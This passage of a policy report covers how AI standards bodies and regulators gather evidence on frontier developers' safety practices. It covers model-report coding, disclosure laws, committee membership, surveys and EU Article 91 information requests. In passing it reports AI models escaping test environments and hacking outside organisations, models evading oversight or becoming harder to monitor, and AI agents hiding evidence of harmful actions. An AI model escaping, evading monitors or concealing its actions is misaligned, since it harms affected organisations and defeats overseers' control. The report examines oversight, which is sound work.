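STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a bad test can pass if the developer describes it fully. If some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. A standards body could use the same arrangement for other sensitive subjects. It would then know that someone competent had seen the evidence, and would not have to hold the evidence itself.

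In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the text met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. All three then resolved disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and invited the companies to object. They had all helped write STREAM, so they knew what its criteria meant but had a stake in the criteria being useful.

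Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one developer for at least one test, and 8 of those were met in full. Individual tests met far fewer. The best-reported test in the Gemini document met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude document met 11 of 23. In OpenAI's report, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. Once one company has published an item, its competitors will find it hard to argue that publishing it is impossible, so a committee can treat such items as candidates for a requirement. No company met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, a full account of elicitation and a statement of what would prove the conclusion wrong. The committee has to find out whether security, cost or habit keeps companies from publishing these.

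Adding one omitted item can change how readers interpret a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from the published literature, and the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test, but readers can learn far more about risk from it than from the original chart. The three reports predate STREAM, so they show developers' practice in spring 2025 and can't show how developers responded to the standard.

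### What the law requires

Developers can stop publishing what they publish voluntarily. Laws in California, New York and the EU require some regular disclosure, as well as reports of serious incidents, and Illinois has added an audit requirement.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Charnock and colleagues cite what the framework must cover, including mitigations for catastrophic risk, a review of those mitigations before release or extensive internal use, and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, either separately or in the system card. Large developers must include a summary of their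 catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. This partly answers the worked clause's question about external evaluators, but the statute does not require developers to give a number of days.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Coders should therefore sometimes be able to record "withheld" where they would once have had to record "silent".

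New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, a standards body can plan from the Act's text but will have no disclosures made under it to read. The Act largely follows California's law, and the passage on internal use that Charnock and colleagues quote is almost identical in both. A committee that codes Californian frameworks now can use the same questions for New York.

The EU AI Act covers more companies, because its documentation duties apply to providers of general-purpose models well below the frontier, with exemptions for some open-source models. Heavier duties and the safety chapter of the code of practice apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

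| Disclosure | Who makes it | To whom | How often | Can a standards body see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Yes, except redactions |
| California: transparency report | Frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | With each new or substantially modified model | Yes, except redactions |
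| California: summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No |
| New York: safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | From 2027 | Yes, once in force |
| New York: summary on internal use | Large frontier developers | The state, in confidence | Quarterly, from 2027 | No |
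| EU Act: technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | The AI Office or national authorities, on request | Kept up to date | No |
| EU Act: information for companies building on the model | The same providers | Those companies | Kept up to date | Only through a company that has it |
| EU Act: summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models, open-source ones included | The public | With each model | Yes |
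| EU code: framework and model report | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | The AI Office | Report by release; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A public summary at most |

The documents in the rows on internal use contain information that drafters can hardly get elsewhere, but drafters cannot see them. California exempts the summaries from its public records law. The EU model report describes how a developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but it goes to the AI Office. Committee members whose companies build on frontier models may have received the EU documentation meant for such companies, and can describe what it usually contains if their contracts allow it.

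Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a developer should report about internal deployment, so two companies could meet the duty with summaries that can't be compared. A standards body could help by writing a common template, without seeing any confidential reports.

A section on internal use in a system card is convenient for the developer, but it appears only with a release and tends to cover only the work that led to that release. The 90-day reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would also cover the time between releases, when a company keeps using its own models. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce than a duty to report "significant changes", which leaves the developer to decide what is significant.

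### The case against relying on disclosure

Critics can object that all this material is selective and mostly unverified. Developers can be selective without lying, for example by reporting only results from models with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone broke the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues also cite worse behaviour in other industries, where Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A checklist of required items would not have exposed either company if the company had filled it in with false figures.

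Requiring companies to disclose weaknesses they find in their own governance may even leave them with less to disclose, because it gives their managers a reason not to look closely. Charnock and colleagues take this risk seriously but do not measure it. They add that a developer could cite a competitor's weaker published practice as proof that its own is good enough.

One reply is that the law can require developers to assess risks as well as publish what they find. Under SB 53, a large developer that stopped assessing risks from internal use would probably breach its own framework. This helps, but the developer writes the framework and can promise very little in it. Confidential reporting also helps, because managers have less to fear from telling a regulator than from publicity. However, standards bodies then don't see the most candid material, and companies may still worry about what the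 regulator will think.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban deters only lies that someone could expose, and it might encourage lawyers to replace specific claims with vague ones. Outside review is a stronger check on developers' statements. METR, for example, has reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

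Selective disclosure is easier to deal with, provided the committee set its questions in advance. If a developer omits the human baseline from a biology test and two competitors include it, the gap shows up in the coding table. The committee can then send the developer the competitors' paragraphs and ask for the same information in the same form.

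## Consultations, committees and surveys

If a standards body finds a gap in a developer's documents and has no legal power to demand the missing information, it has to ask for it. The developer may ignore the question, answer through its lawyers, or send an engineer who knows the answer. The response also depends on how the body asks. People are more guarded when writing for a public record than when speaking in an interview, and a company that has no time for an open question may still correct a draft that misdescribes its work.

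### Public calls for comment

NIST seeks public input in two ways. A "request for information" is a set of questions that the agency publishes before it has a draft. Replies are voluntary, unlike replies to regulators' information requests. A call for comment comes with a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set a deadline of 31 March 2026 for comments on draft advice about benchmark tests, an area where the agency thought consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST's latest call, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened on 24 November and gives people 90 days to comment. "SI" here means AI, and uplift is how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

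Replies to consultations usually give an organisation's agreed position and rarely contain anything a competitor could use. Objections are the most useful part for a drafter. If a company writes that 20 working days of outside testing is unworkable, the committee can ask how many days the company's last outside evaluator had.

Workshops bring in more people but take longer to produce a text. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report of a meeting that more than 400 people attended on 14 May. The report came out almost six months later, on 2 November. A summary of so many people's views is useful for choosing topics, but a drafter can rarely trace a practice in it to a particular developer.

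### Who sits on the committees

Experts who know a practice can write it into the text themselves if they sit on the committee, and other members can question them over months or years. The quality of the evidence therefore depends on who attends. Attendance is hard to check at JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC's joint committee for AI Act standards, because the two organisations publish no list of participants and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else was in a meeting.

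In its 2025 report *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people involved in JTC 21. It found most of them by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name, then added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved and a few from sources such as conference biographies. Of the 143, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

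This membership list is incomplete. The researchers could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved. Consultants have a clearer reason than civil servants to advertise a seat, since mentioning it can win them clients, although the researchers saw no reason to assume a bias. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the share of corporations and consultancies would be 39 per cent if everyone missing from the list came from outside industry, and 68 per cent if everyone missing came from industry. In its reply, the Commission acknowledged that industry still had the majority, which largely settles the matter. Published national lists show the same pattern, with industry holding 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch AI committee and over half of the 89 on the British one, which had two members from civil society.

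Headcounts may also understate a large company's influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch, and consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on a national committee said that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Both accounts are anonymous, but a former consumer representative described the same behaviour under her own name.

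The Commission defended industry's majority on JTC 21 as "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical" and said such standards should draw on industry's knowledge. It added that civil society had clearly more experts in this work than in work on other safety rules. The need for industry's knowledge is hard to dispute, because only developers' staff can answer many questions about frontier practice from direct experience. But a committee can take evidence from them without giving them most of the seats. An industry majority also doesn't guarantee knowledge of frontier development. More than half the corporate members were from European companies, in fields such as telecoms and medical devices. Corporate Europe Observatory found current staff of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei but named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. JTC 21 could therefore have many industry experts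 but hardly anyone who had prepared a frontier model for release.

A dispute over quality management shows the corporate members' influence and its limits. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Others objected that it dealt with organisations, while the AI Act deals with products. The Commission agreed that it did not fit, partly because ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The committee lost more than a year before it went through the text line by line, departing from it where necessary. The companies did not fully get their way, but they had supplied the text that the other members had to argue against. A civil liberties researcher on the committee said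 that drafting often begins with an empty page, and that those who already have an internal policy can set the framing.

Public authorities also try to influence the committees. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that the Commission has taken part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights, and that it admitted this was exceptional. They warn that such intervention might damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

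A committee that wants to use its members as sources can keep an internal register of each expert's employer and each consultant's client. It can then count seven people from one company as one source. It should also note whether a speaker is describing what their own team did or giving an opinion on what is feasible. Some facts, such as release plans, are better collected from each company separately, because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other.

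### How the EU drafted its code

The EU developed a code of practice for general-purpose AI without waiting for a standards committee. Outside chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, led the drafting in four working groups. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission reported 430 written submissions. Developers of general-purpose models also attended workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, without the other participants.

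The first draft of the code appeared in November 2024, less than four months after the AI Act became law. Two more drafts followed, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. This was much faster than the three years EN 18286 took, although a code needs no vote by national delegations.

The list of risks that developers must always assess changed between drafts. The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk. The final code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. It drops large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research from the list. Anyone can find such changes by comparing the drafts, but the comparison doesn't show who asked for a change or what evidence they gave, so a body that runs a similar process should publish a short reason for each major change.

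Corporate Europe Observatory expected the developers to do most of the work and called the setting at least as friendly to industry as the standards committees. This was a forecast, made when only the first draft was out. There is a reasonable case for separate sessions, since an engineer may explain a failed safeguard to a few chairs but not to hundreds of strangers. But in these sessions only other developers can contradict a developer, and they have similar interests on costs and deadlines. The chairs could write down each factual claim, remove the company's name, and ask outside evaluators whether it matches what they have seen.

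### A consortium with signed terms

NIST also runs a research consortium, which it founded in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and gave it six task groups, including one on testing AI systems and one on chemical and biological security. NIST admits organisations with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis, so the membership is not a representative sample of the field.

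An organisation first sends a letter of interest, which NIST will not treat as proprietary even if it contains company secrets. After screening, the organisation signs a cooperative research agreement. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* say that the agreement must name every individual who contributes, even informally. A developer therefore has to amend the agreement to bring in the engineer who ran a particular test, even for one afternoon. Members must use set wording to describe their participation in public, and they must send NIST drafts of any outside articles, such as op-eds, for clearance. These terms may make companies more comfortable taking part, but they also mean that a standards committee outside the consortium can't rely on members to pass on what they learn there.

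NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026. ExecutiveGov reported that by October, members of another group, Task Group 8, had given feedback on the government's practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The group is for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A consortium can therefore get a draft to the right people within weeks or months once the contracts are in place. Outsiders can see the finished document but can't easily tell which parts the developers changed.

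### Drafts that invite correction

According to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, slides by project leader Dunietz, people kept telling NIST that standards were urgently needed and that developing them required expertise from many kinds of people. These needs conflict because consulting more people usually takes longer. NIST's "zero drafts" pilot project is meant to meet both by doing most of the consulting before a formal committee starts work.

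NIST first proposes topics and asks which ones matter most, how to limit their scope and what existing work to use. For each topic it chooses, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it through further rounds. It then submits the draft to a standards organisation as a proposal for a new project. The organisation may reject the proposal, and if it accepts, its own experts will probably change the text.

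| Zero draft | Content | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Lists of what public documents on a model or dataset should or could contain | First full draft in July; comments closed on 16 September; the next version may be the last before submission |
| Testing and evaluation | A general framework for planning tests, without specific methods | Outline published; full draft still to come at NIST's last update, on 30 July |

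The project began in March 2025, so the first full draft took about 16 months. If the documentation draft now went to ISO, where a standard takes at least 18 months, it could hardly become a standard before 2028, and by then it would rest partly on what people told NIST in 2025. A body that adopts this method should date the evidence behind each clause so that the formal committee knows what to recheck.

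Developers respond more precisely to drafts than to open questions. Given a draft list of fields, a developer can say that it doesn't record one of them, or that disclosing another would expose a security measure. But submissions to NIST enter the public record, so a developer that corrects a draft in detail also reveals its practices to competitors. Some corrections are therefore likely to come through an industry group, as they did when the Frontier Model Forum commented on the testing outline. The drafter then learns the members' common position but not each company's practices.

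### Interviews, and what to ask in them

Interviews are better for learning things that people won't put in writing, but interviewees may restrict how their answers can be used. Hennessy and Mügge talked to many policymakers and lobbyists in Brussels, including in ten research interviews, and most would speak freely only off the record and without a recording. They compared these accounts with other material but could not attribute some of their claims to a source. A standards body can't easily defend a clause that rests on unattributed claims. It can use off-the-record conversations to find out which documents exist and who holds them, and then request them.

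The first rule for a good question is to ask about the most recent actual case. People asked about a policy describe what ought to happen, often sincerely. The interviewer should specify the case, because a company left to choose an example would choose one that reflects well on it. The most recent case may be unusual, so it helps to ask about the one before it as well.

The second rule is to ask for a record of that case, even a heavily redacted one. The questions below follow both rules.

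| Weak question | Better question | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Do external evaluators get enough time? | For your last release, when could the evaluator first run a test, and when did you decide to release? | Access log and decision, with only the dates visible |
| Do you review alerts about AI agents used inside the company? | Who handled the last serious alert, and what did they do? | The entry for that alert, without technical details |
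| Can the safety team delay a release? | When did it last ask for a delay, and who decided? | The request and the reply |
| Would this requirement be feasible? | How many staff hours did you spend the last time you did this? | Project plan or time records |

The third rule is to ask two people in different roles, preferably separately and on the same day. Suppose a release manager says outside tests finished before the decision, but the engineer who ran them remembers sending results two days after it. One of them may have forgotten, or they may mean different tests. Either way, the committee knows which dates to ask for. If both give the same answer in nearly the same words, they may have prepared together, so their agreement adds little.

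### Surveying technical staff

A survey puts the same questions to many people and doesn't depend on what a company's spokespeople know. METR (2026) ran one from February to April 2026 on how much AI tools help technical workers, and published the results in May. The 349 people surveyed included 129 academics or PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR did not run the survey inside the frontier developers, but would like to see a similar exercise there.

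Most of the work went into defining what to measure. People tend to answer in terms of speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. METR cared more about value, meaning how much more useful work a person produces. The two can differ widely. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken far longer but that the project hardly needed. METR asked one question about speed and three about value. One of the value questions asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

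The median estimate of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording, compared with 3 times for speed. On one value question, the median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with 2.5 times expected a year later. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but, to METR's surprise, did not. Nobody would have noticed this discrepancy if METR had asked only one of them.

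These survey answers are perceptions, and in a METR study from early 2025 people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. For this survey, METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier study.

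METR also used a convenience sample, recruiting people it could reach through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, even though it paid most participants. METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses because they contained contradictory or impossible answers, but this can't correct for who chose to reply. At the same response rate, a standards body that emailed 1,000 engineers at frontier developers would hear from about 20.

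METR recommends shorter surveys and careful definitions. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about gains from AI, since they may give more grounded answers than individual staff. That advice doesn't apply to every question about practice. For example, the engineer on duty knows whether anyone read last night's alerts, though a manager may know better what the team produced.

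In the survey, METR also asked which permissions people give AI systems, how they review the systems' work, and whether an AI had taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence. These questions come closer than the rest of the survey to what a safety standard needs, but METR has not yet analysed the answers in detail. Anthropic already surveys its own staff about AI tools, but on a small scale. METR counts fewer than 20 participants in the surveys reported in two of Anthropic's system cards and 130 in a poll reported in a third.

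If a developer agrees to a survey, the standards body should ask for the number of staff in each relevant role and draw the names at random itself. Otherwise the company can choose who answers.

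## Formal requests for information

A developer risks much more by ignoring a regulator that can set a deadline and impose a fine than by declining a survey or an interview. In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act gives the European Commission this power over providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to use it, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. Standards bodies can't send such requests themselves, but they can model their own on well-written ones, and they have some indirect ways of getting a regulator to ask their questions.

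### From dialogue to deadline

The AI Office can choose to begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The European Commission's official online copy of *Article 91*, as at 27 July 2026, does not specify the dialogue's form. A dialogue can improve the later request because the developer can explain which records it keeps and what it calls them. Contact was already frequent before the formal powers began. In late July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them about tests in which the companies' models had hacked outside organisations. The officials were still considering whether to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

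A formal request can cover documentation that the developer must already keep under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55. It can also cover any additional information the Commission needs to assess whether the developer complies. This scope is broad, but the Commission must be able to connect each question to a legal duty, so it couldn't use Article 91 merely to help a standards committee find out which of several lawful practices works best.

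A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum period for replying, so the Commission chooses the deadline. The people who legally represent the company must supply the answers. Their lawyers may answer for them, but the company remains fully responsible for what the lawyers send.

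Outsiders can prompt a request in two ways. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can ask the Commission to send one. The panel must give reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its own work. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and a well-supported complaint may lead to a request, according to a lawyers' account of the new powers on Mondaq. A standards committee has no right to trigger a request, but it could send the panel a short note on a gap it has documented, for instance that no developer will say how it handles outside evaluators' findings. The Commission may still decide not to send a request.

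The consequences of not replying are less clear. Article 91 makes answering compulsory, and Mondaq warns of fines for ignoring a request. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission sends a second request, and a company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. Sources also disagree about the maximum fine, which Mondaq puts at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts at 1 per cent.

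### When the answers are not enough

If the replies are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline for providing it. This may include access through a programming interface and access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that runs it. It can cover every level of access the developer gives its own staff, and more. The developer must not impose technical restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can have the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

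The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When it checks their independence, it considers shared ownership, management and staff, as well as any contract with the developer or one of its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. This check is sensible, but people with recent experience of testing frontier models have often gained it under contract to a frontier developer. The Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. Developers can object to an expert if they give reasons.

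None of this requires the Commission to open formal proceedings first. It must open proceedings to impose a fine, and the developer gets at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before proceedings begin.

The threat of an evaluation puts strong pressure on a developer to answer a request, but an evaluation can't replace every answer. Testers with full access can find out whether a safeguard works, but they can't tell from the model whether the safety team asked for a delay and a manager refused. The Commission still needs documents for that.

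### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the letters to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

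There has been more confusion about what the requests cover than about their date. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two sets of requests in her interview with Euractiv.

| | Safety and security | Copyright and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models; Virkkunen gave no number | More than 30 companies |
| How the Commission chose them | It left out some providers with which it had been in close dialogue | They had not published a summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright |
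| Subjects | Protecting the model from theft by people or by AI; access for external evaluators; use of outside safety recommendations; monitoring after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules; the missing summaries |

Press reports soon merged the two. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia were involved, and listed safety, security and training together as the subject. A reader could easily conclude that the EU had questioned all of them about safety. Mätzler's account differs slightly from Virkkunen's. He describes additional questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, which might mean one letter with an extra part. On either account, only a smaller group had to answer the safety questions.

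Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), she told European news agencies in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Even a complete list of recipients would not identify suspects or be a representative sample of the industry. A developer missing from it may have answered the same questions informally, though presumably without Article 91's warning about misleading answers.

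### What came of the answers

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that by 9 November, eleven weeks after the date Mätzler gives, the companies had replied to the first requests and the AI Office was analysing the answers. She said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November about their models' escapes from test environments. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, she said, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

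The new questions were narrower than those of August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a Commission spokesperson, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The first two questions call for a number and a list of places, which the Commission can compare with incident reports it already holds. The companies could still answer the third with a general statement about lessons learned, unless the request asked for dates and documents.

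Reports disagree about when the Commission first asked about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the questions came in October. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already linked the AI Office's inquiries to the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, says the AI Office acted because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. The Commission may have asked an earlier round of questions on the same subject. The date Virkkunen gave is the best evidence for the November questions.

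Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the companies' replies. After three months of formal questioning, the public therefore knew which subjects the regulator cared about, but not how any developer handles them.

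The questions about the incidents also exposed a legal weakness. The AI Act contains exemptions for research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during internal testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Someone drafting a request can reduce the problem by tying each question to a duty that plainly applies. For example, the Commission could ask how a developer updated the risk assessment for a model already on the EU market after a related model escaped. That question doesn't depend on whether the Act covers the escape itself.

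### A request that a brochure cannot answer

One of the August subjects was how developers use safety recommendations from outside. If a regulator asked a developer how it takes account of recommendations from external experts, the developer could reply that it works closely with leading experts and integrates their feedback throughout development. That reply would answer the question and might well be true, but it would be very hard to penalise, because nobody can show that an answer is incomplete without knowing what a complete one would contain.

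The invented request below splits the question into three. The period for all three is 1 February to 31 July 2026.

| Question | Record to supply | Responsible officer |
|---|---|---|
| Which safety or security recommendations did external evaluators make to you in this period, in writing or orally, and on what date did you receive each one? | The evaluators' reports and messages, notes of oral recommendations, and an index of all of them | Head of external testing |
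| For each recommendation, did you accept, reject or postpone it, when, and for what reason? | The entry or minute written when you made the decision | The executive who approved the release |
| For each recommendation you accepted, when did the change take effect in the model or system available to users, and how did you check that it worked? | The change log and the result of the repeat test | Head of deployment safeguards |

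The fixed period, like the named case in an interview, stops the developer from choosing its best example. It should include an ordinary month as well as a release, and it should end before the developer knew the question was coming. Asking for a record made at the time makes it harder for the developer to give reasons that it came up with later. The named officer gives the regulator someone to contact with follow-up questions. Article 91 already determines who answers on the company's behalf, so the request should ask for this officer's name and confirmation as part of the information, in addition to the company's formal reply.

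The regulator may not be able to interview this officer afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations, but Mondaq ties interviews and inspections of premises to Article 75a, which concerns certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. When requesting information about a model, the regulator therefore has to get what it needs in writing.

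A few standing instructions close the remaining gaps:

- Supply existing documents in their original form. A summary written for the reply may accompany them but can't replace them.
- If the answer is "none", say so. If a record does not exist, say that too, and explain how staff made the decision without it.
- Define the terms that a lawyer might narrow. "External evaluator" here should include unpaid researchers and government institutes, and "recommendation" should include one the developer thought trivial.
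- Where you remove confidential details, leave a text that still makes sense and briefly describe each thing you removed. The Commission can already demand this in formal proceedings under the August rules.

Suppose the developer lists 12 recommendations and says it accepted nine and put five into effect before release. Most system cards would reveal less than this. If an evaluator remembers making 14, the regulator can ask about the missing two, which might be duplicates or the ones the developer least wanted to discuss. Article 91 requests go only to the provider, so the evaluator would have to volunteer its list, if its contract allows.

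A thorough red team may report hundreds of findings, and requesting every document on each would overwhelm both the regulator and the developer. The regulator can instead ask for the complete index first and then choose 20 entries at random for full documentation. It should announce its choice only after receiving the index, so that the developer can't tidy up the relevant files or leave awkward items out of the index.

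Precise questions reveal only what the drafter thought to ask about. A company can answer all three perfectly while its real problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in recommendations that evaluators never made because they had too little access. A final open question, such as which outside criticism from the period the company now considers most serious, gives a candid developer the chance to mention such a problem. A standards committee can send the same three questions as a voluntary request. It can't fine anyone for a poor answer, but it can publish how many developers gave full replies and how many gave vague ones.

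### Few staff, foreign companies

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. At the end of July, Fortune reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Even if all of them joined the safety staff, fewer than 80 people would have to read replies, follow up incidents and prepare evaluations for every general-purpose model in the EU. The scientific panel and the lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, can help, but panel members are independent experts, not case handlers. The small staff is another reason to ask for dates and indexes, which one official can compare across ten companies in a day or two. Ten long narratives would take much longer to read, and the official would still have to ask each company what happened when.

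Someone also has to check the answers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. The Commission seems to share part of this concern. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise, the Commission was building secure test environments in September so that it would not have to rely on providers' statements alone.

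Most leading developers are based outside the EU, but Article 91 lets a provider's representative answer a request, so it doesn't have to go through a foreign court. The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market, so it has little influence over a company that doesn't offer its models there. Politics may also affect how hard it presses. Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. In December, the spokesperson confirmed replies only from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear how fully the other recipients, including the Chinese ones, answered.

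Regulators elsewhere can demand or gather evidence from the same companies, but for different purposes. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of consumer harms. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has supervised ten developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build, and reported on that work in October 2026. Its remit is personal data, so a committee writing about training data might find such supervision very useful, while one writing about tests for cyberattack skills probably would not. A regulator's legal purpose determines what it may ask, so a committee should choose which regulator to approach by that purpose rather than by the companies involved.

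### Getting the answers to people who write standards

The replies to the August requests cover much of what someone drafting a frontier AI standard would want to know, including how much access evaluators get and what monitoring continues after release. But the AI Office received them for enforcement, and the law restricts what it may share, even with a committee whose standard the Commission requested.

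Standards bodies can still benefit in part from information that the AI Office keeps confidential. The Office could publish its questions, which would reveal no company's secrets and would let a standards committee ask other developers the same things. It could also describe practices in aggregate, although anonymity is hard to preserve with so few recipients. When the Commission assesses a draft European standard against the Act, its officials can object to a clause they know is weaker than current practice without saying which company does better, but the drafters would have to trust the objection without being able to examine the evidence.

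A committee could instead ask the developer for the relevant parts of its reply, with the confidential details removed, as it could with the model reports that signatories of the EU code send to the AI Office. The company may worry that a voluntary disclosure will be used against it, and its lawyers will probably advise it to wait until the proceedings end. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that could take longer than the committee has.

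## Testing models before and after release

A committee that wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards withstand attacks, will get a better answer by testing the model than by asking its developer. Few standards bodies have the staff to run such tests, so they mostly rely on the findings that government institutes and outside evaluators are free to share.

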